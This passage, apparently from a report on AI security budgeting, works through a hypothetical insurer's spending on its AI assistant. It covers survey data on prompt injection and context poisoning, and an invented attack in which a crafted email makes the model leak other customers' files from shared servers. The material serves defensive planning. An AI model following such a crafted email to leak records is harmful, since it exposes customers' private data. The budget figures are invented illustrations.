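None of these growth rates suits a system whose exposure is growing quickly. If the insurer raised its stage A budget of $41,000 by 12%, it would have $46,000 for stage B, where the best amount is $347,000. Suppose the whole company has revenue of $500 million and spends 0.75% of it, or $3.75 million, on security. If that budget grew by 5%, the extra $188,000 would not cover the additional $306,000 needed for stage B, so the company would have to cut something else. Shifting money in this way seems to be common. Nearly 90% of RH-ISAC's respondents expected to invest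 more in AI-related security, but 28% were moving existing money to pay for it and 42% saw no meaningful effect on the total.

### Securing AI and buying AI tools

"AI security spending" can mean spending to protect AI systems, to defend against attackers who use AI, or to buy AI tools for the security team. BCG describes these three markets separately, but its 12% figure covers all cybersecurity spending. Of the leaders PwC surveyed, 45% said securing AI and autonomous agents influenced their spending priorities, and 46% said AI-enabled attacks did. RH-ISAC asked about "AI-related security initiatives", which could include any of the three.

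A company could spend heavily on AI tools for security and still spend nothing on its own AI assistant's permissions. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, found that 9% of senior security leaders devote at least a quarter of their cybersecurity budget to such tools, and it expects 48% to do so within two years. Among the firms that answered BCG's question on AI controls, only 23% monitored or logged their agents, and fewer than 20% used prompt injection detection.

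The insurer should therefore classify each purchase by what it protects. A tool that reads alerts for the whole company belongs in the general security budget. If the tool also monitors the assistant, the insurer can charge that share of the tool's cost to the assistant's budget.

### Whether security leaders worry about the wrong threats

A budget based on what security leaders worry about could go to the wrong threats. Cognizant (2026) polled 201 senior security leaders at US organisations. Only 38% named prompt injection as a top concern, yet 93% reported experiencing it. For context poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information a model works from, the figures were 26% and 92%. Cognizant, which sells cybersecurity services, including services for securing AI, concludes that leaders worry least about the threats that occur most.

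The 93% figure for prompt injection is hard to accept because, in the same poll, Cognizant reports that 83% of organisations had an AI-related security incident in the last 24 months. If 93% had suffered prompt injection, at least 93% should have had an incident. Respondents may have counted blocked attempts as prompt injection but not as incidents. Or the 93% may describe a subgroup, such as the leaders who named prompt injection as a concern. In that case, the concerned leaders would be the ones whose organisations had incidents, and the two figures would be consistent.

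Organisations whose security is led by a CISO were the most likely to report incidents (93%), which Cognizant attributes to better detection. But organisations with complete visibility of their AI systems were less likely than average to report them (71%). Better visibility can help a firm notice more incidents and also prevent some, and a poll can't separate the two effects.

Other surveys give very different rates, largely because their questions differ. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* describes a survey of 1,042 professionals by Check Point, which sells security products. Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* describes one by Sprinto, which sells compliance software.

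| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | An AI-enabled attack in the last 12 months | 89% |
| Cognizant | An AI-related security incident in the last 24 months | 83% |
| Check Point | An AI-related incident, including employees' unauthorised use of AI | 54% |
| Sprinto | A major AI-related incident in the past year | Nearly one in three |

In Check Point's survey another 24% could not say whether they had had an incident, because they lacked visibility.

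Even an accurate count of incidents would not show that leaders have the wrong priorities, because it doesn't measure damage. A firm that blocks a hundred emails containing prompt injections each month may reasonably worry more about one stolen password. To judge those priorities, researchers would need data on the financial losses from each type of attack, with every firm using the same definitions.

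Case records are better evidence than opinion polls. IT Brew also describes Verizon's 2026 breach report, which covers more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and November 2025. These events were investigated, but the report can include only those that somebody noticed. The AI findings that IT Brew reports from it concern employees' use of AI services and attackers' use of AI, so they don't provide an estimate of losses from prompt injection.

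There is even less evidence on which controls reduce harm. Firms in BCG's survey with seven or more AI-specific controls reported significant harm less often than firms with three or fewer, but the groups contained 18 and 26 respondents, so a few different answers could remove most of the gap. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford says that no large study has followed organisations over time to compare incident rates under specific technical controls and under broader governance rules. Koyejo expects specific controls to do better, and co-founded Virtue AI, a company that works on them.

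Survey answers can still help a company decide what to test. Half of the security and technology executives in PwC's survey put attacks on AI systems among their top five gaps in preparedness, according to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list*. An insurer could respond by testing its assistant, and should then base its budget on the results.

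### A cost-effectiveness ranking for the whole field

The field-wide agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranks projects by expert judgement. The researchers interviewed five people, out of 30 they had invited, to help draw up a first list. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated the effort each would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They then calculated

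cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The table gives the five highest scores among the 20 projects for which they published figures, and two projects that experts considered more important.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| An open library of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
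| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Advice on responding to AI incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| A risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing, which protects data and weights while a computer uses them | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The published list of the ten most cost-effective areas leaves out the audit protocols, according to a note in the appendix, but the list of the most important areas includes them.

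Small changes in the votes could rearrange this ranking. The researchers converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts, so a single rating of 5 counts as much as ten ratings of 4. With at most 14 voters, the library's average importance of 8.75 and its published spread of votes are possible only if 12 people rated it and exactly one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, too low for the top ten.

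Some of the results also suit companies where several of the agenda's writers work. Irregular sells audits and red-teaming, the second and third projects in the table, and the fifth project is close to Watertight AI's products. But workshop participants rated the projects' importance, and an open library isn't an obvious product for either company.

The ranking is poor guidance for a single buyer. Its "cost" includes effort and difficulty of coordination as well as money. It also divides by existing efforts, which makes sense for a funder looking for neglected work, but an insurer benefits when many people have already worked on a control, because it can buy the result. Permission frameworks score 0.03 as a project to develop for the whole field, but a permission check on the insurer's own database is a much smaller job. The insurer can reasonably take one suggestion from the list, a written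 plan for responding to AI incidents, which it would need anyway and can draft cheaply.

### The insurer's three-year plan

Suppose the insurer spends one year at each stage. The totals below are the best amounts to spend each year, calculated with the Gordon-Loeb formula and the same invented inputs as before. The division of each total is a judgement, because the formula treats security as a single product.

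| | Year 1: stage A | Year 2: stage B | Year 3: stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design limits and access control | $20,000 | $170,000 | $210,000 |
| Testing | $8,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| Detection and response | $13,000 | $107,000 | $212,000 |
| **Total** | **$41,000** | **$347,000** | **$532,000** |
| Reserve held in addition | None | $168,000 | $168,000 |

Design limits take about half of the money in the first two years. At stage B the worst loss is a leak of claims files, which nobody can undo, so the insurer needs the permission check before the assistant reads its first email. It will have to pay for most of that check during year 1, although the table lists the money under the stage it protects. A half-finished check may protect almost nothing, so if the full check costs $250,000, the insurer should cover the shortfall from the other budget lines or postpone stage B.

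Detection and response grow to 40% of the budget in year 3 because fraudulent refunds add up until somebody stops them. The money pays for alerts, people who can switch off the refund function at night, and logs that the assistant can't alter.

How often a firm tests an AI agent should depend on the agent's risk. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-management company 1Password, recommends in Help Net Security that firms continuously test agents that have access to sensitive data or live systems, and check others periodically. A change to the model or its prompt should automatically trigger a fixed set of attacks, and people should investigate only meaningful differences in the results. Under this approach, the insurer would need periodic checks at stage A and automatic tests from stage B. Koyejo's laboratory found that choosing attacks automatically cut computing costs by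 42% to 58% compared with simpler approaches, so the same testing budget may now cover more tests.

The full reserve is $168,000, the difference between the best stage C budget with a new class of attack ($700,000) and without one ($532,000). At stage A the same calculation gives $37,000. The insurer could also switch off the assistant without much harm at that stage, because only 50 employees use it, so the insurer holds no reserve in year 1. From year 2 it sets aside the full $168,000 and carries over whatever it doesn't spend. If the money could otherwise earn 5%, holding it costs at most $8,400 a year.

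That figure assumes that a new class raises the initial breach probability from 0.5 to 0.8. If the probability rose only to 0.6, the insurer would need $60,000, and if it rose to 1, $262,000. If the new class also made each dollar of security spending a quarter as effective, the insurer would need another $668,000. Holding a reserve that large isn't sensible, so the insurer also has to plan what it would switch off.

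### What releases the reserve

Without written conditions, managers will be tempted to spend the reserve on ordinary overruns, or the finance department will take it back at the end of the year. The insurer could use these rules:

- **A credible source describes an attack that the insurer's controls don't target.** The head of security may spend up to $10,000 on testing it against a copy of the assistant.
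- **The attack exposes customers' records in the test.** The insurer recalculates its best budget and releases the difference, even if no criminal has used the attack, because the first loss could be irreversible.
- **The attack produces only capped refunds in the test.** The insurer waits, since it can survive the first loss and learn from it.
- **Somebody uses the attack against the insurer, or against a firm with the same components.** The head of security may release the recalculated amount the same day.

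A longer attack catalogue, a supplier's warning or an alarming survey is not a reason to release money. A planned increase in users or permissions isn't one either, because it belongs in the ordinary budget and should already have led the insurer to revise its threat model.

### A new class in month 14

In the insurer's second month at stage B, researchers publish an attack, which is invented for this example. The supplier's servers process several requests together to save money, and a specially written email makes the model include fragments of other files on the same server in its output. The permission check doesn't prevent this, because another employee has legitimately opened each of those files.

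The head of security releases $10,000 for tests. Within a week, the testers get a fake customer's medical details to appear in another customer's summary. The insurer estimates that its initial breach probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. With the insurer's current controls, the yearly chance of a $4 million breach rises from 11% to 18%, and the expected yearly loss rises from $447,000 to about $716,000.

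The attack works best when the hostile text is in an attachment, so the insurer stops the assistant from reading attachments, a change that takes effect the same afternoon. Employees open them instead, which costs $4,000 a month in extra work. Suppose the tests suggest that this removes half of the increase, leaving an initial probability of 0.65. The expected loss then falls by about $134,000 a year, or $11,000 a month, which is more than the restriction costs.

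Turning attachments off lowers the insurer's best extra spending from $118,000 to about $63,000. The insurer spends $38,000 on a year of separate servers for its requests, $15,000 on decoy records, and $10,000 on the tests. The decoy records trigger an alarm if their contents appear in any other customer's summary. Before signing for the full year, the insurer rents the separate servers for a month and repeats the attack. If fragments still leak, it should cancel the servers and end the assistant's access to customers' records.

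The yearly chance of a breach is now about 12.7%, and the expected loss is $510,000, which is $63,000 more than before the attack appeared. A senior manager should accept that expected loss in writing and confirm that the insurer could survive losing $4 million, because the formula doesn't account for whether it could.

Stage C customers will need to send photographs of receipts, so the insurer will have to bring attachments back. The year 3 budget should therefore rise from $532,000 to $700,000. The increase belongs in the ordinary budget because the attack is no longer a surprise. The reserve still holds $105,000, and the insurer doesn't have to refill it. Even if the breach probability rose to its maximum of 1, the best stage C budget would be $794,000, and the reserve could cover the extra $94,000. The reserve could still fall short if spending became less effective.

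### Delaying stage C instead of spending more

The insurer can also postpone stage C. Before the new attack, moving from stage B to stage C added about $31,000 a month in security spending and expected loss. The move now adds about $44,000 a month, after allowing for the employees who open attachments at stage B.

Suppose customers' direct access to the assistant would save the insurer $38,000 a month. Launching was worthwhile before the attack appeared, but it would now lose about $6,000 a month. If the supplier expects to fix its servers by month 28, the insurer should wait for the fix, test it, and then launch. If direct access would instead save $100,000 a month, the insurer should launch on time and fund the $700,000 budget.

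A delay works even when no available control does, and the insurer can reverse it at any time. A security team may overlook its cost, because the forgone savings would appear in another department's accounts. Pausing seems common, since 82% of the leaders in Cognizant's poll said they had paused an AI deployment over security concerns in the past year. The percentage doesn't show how long the pauses lasted or whether they were worth it.

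### Which choices come from the models

Most of the plan's precise numbers depend on estimates that could be badly wrong.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Yearly totals | The Gordon-Loeb formula, with invented inputs |
| Size of the reserve | The same formula, plus a guess about how much a new class raises the breach probability |
| No reserve in year 1 | Judgement: the insurer can switch the assistant off |
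| Division of each year's money | Judgement, guided by evidence that limits on actions outlast filters and that faster repair reduces accumulating losses |
| Events that release the reserve | The condition for buying early or waiting, turned into rules by judgement |
| Switching off attachments | The formula, plus estimates of the risk removed and the extra work |
| Delaying stage C | The formula, plus an estimate of the savings from launching |

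Judgement matters most in deciding how to divide the money. An insurer that spent all $347,000 on filters at stage B would match the formula's total but might still leave every customer's record open to an adaptive attacker.

### Measurements that should change next year's plan

Each autumn the insurer should replace the plan's guesses with its own measurements. The most useful measurement is the success rate of adaptive attacks by the strongest attacker its testers can use. If a lower success rate justified reducing the initial breach probability from 0.5 to 0.3, the stage C budget would fall from $532,000 to about $390,000. The insurer can also use these tests to update its estimate of how effective each control is and decide which ones to stop paying for.

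The insurer should measure the largest loss one successful attack could cause by counting the records a session can reach and the refunds it can issue before somebody stops it. If the possible loss at stage C doubled to $16 million, the best budget would rise to $794,000, unless the insurer reduced that loss by tightening the limits on records and refunds.

An organization's response times affect how it divides its security budget. If refund fraud runs for three days before anyone notices, detection probably deserves more money. If an alarm sounds within minutes but nobody with the authority to stop payments is on duty until morning, changing the night rota may help more than buying another tool.

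The insurer also needs a complete list of its AI systems, including tools that employees have adopted without permission. Only 38% of the organisations in Cognizant's poll said they had complete visibility of their AI systems. A department that connects a second assistant to the claims database adds exposure that the plan doesn't cover.

The number of incidents is harder to interpret, because adding decoy records could raise it on its own. If the number triples while the monitors and email volume stay the same, the insurer has probably underestimated its breach probability and should recalculate the budget.
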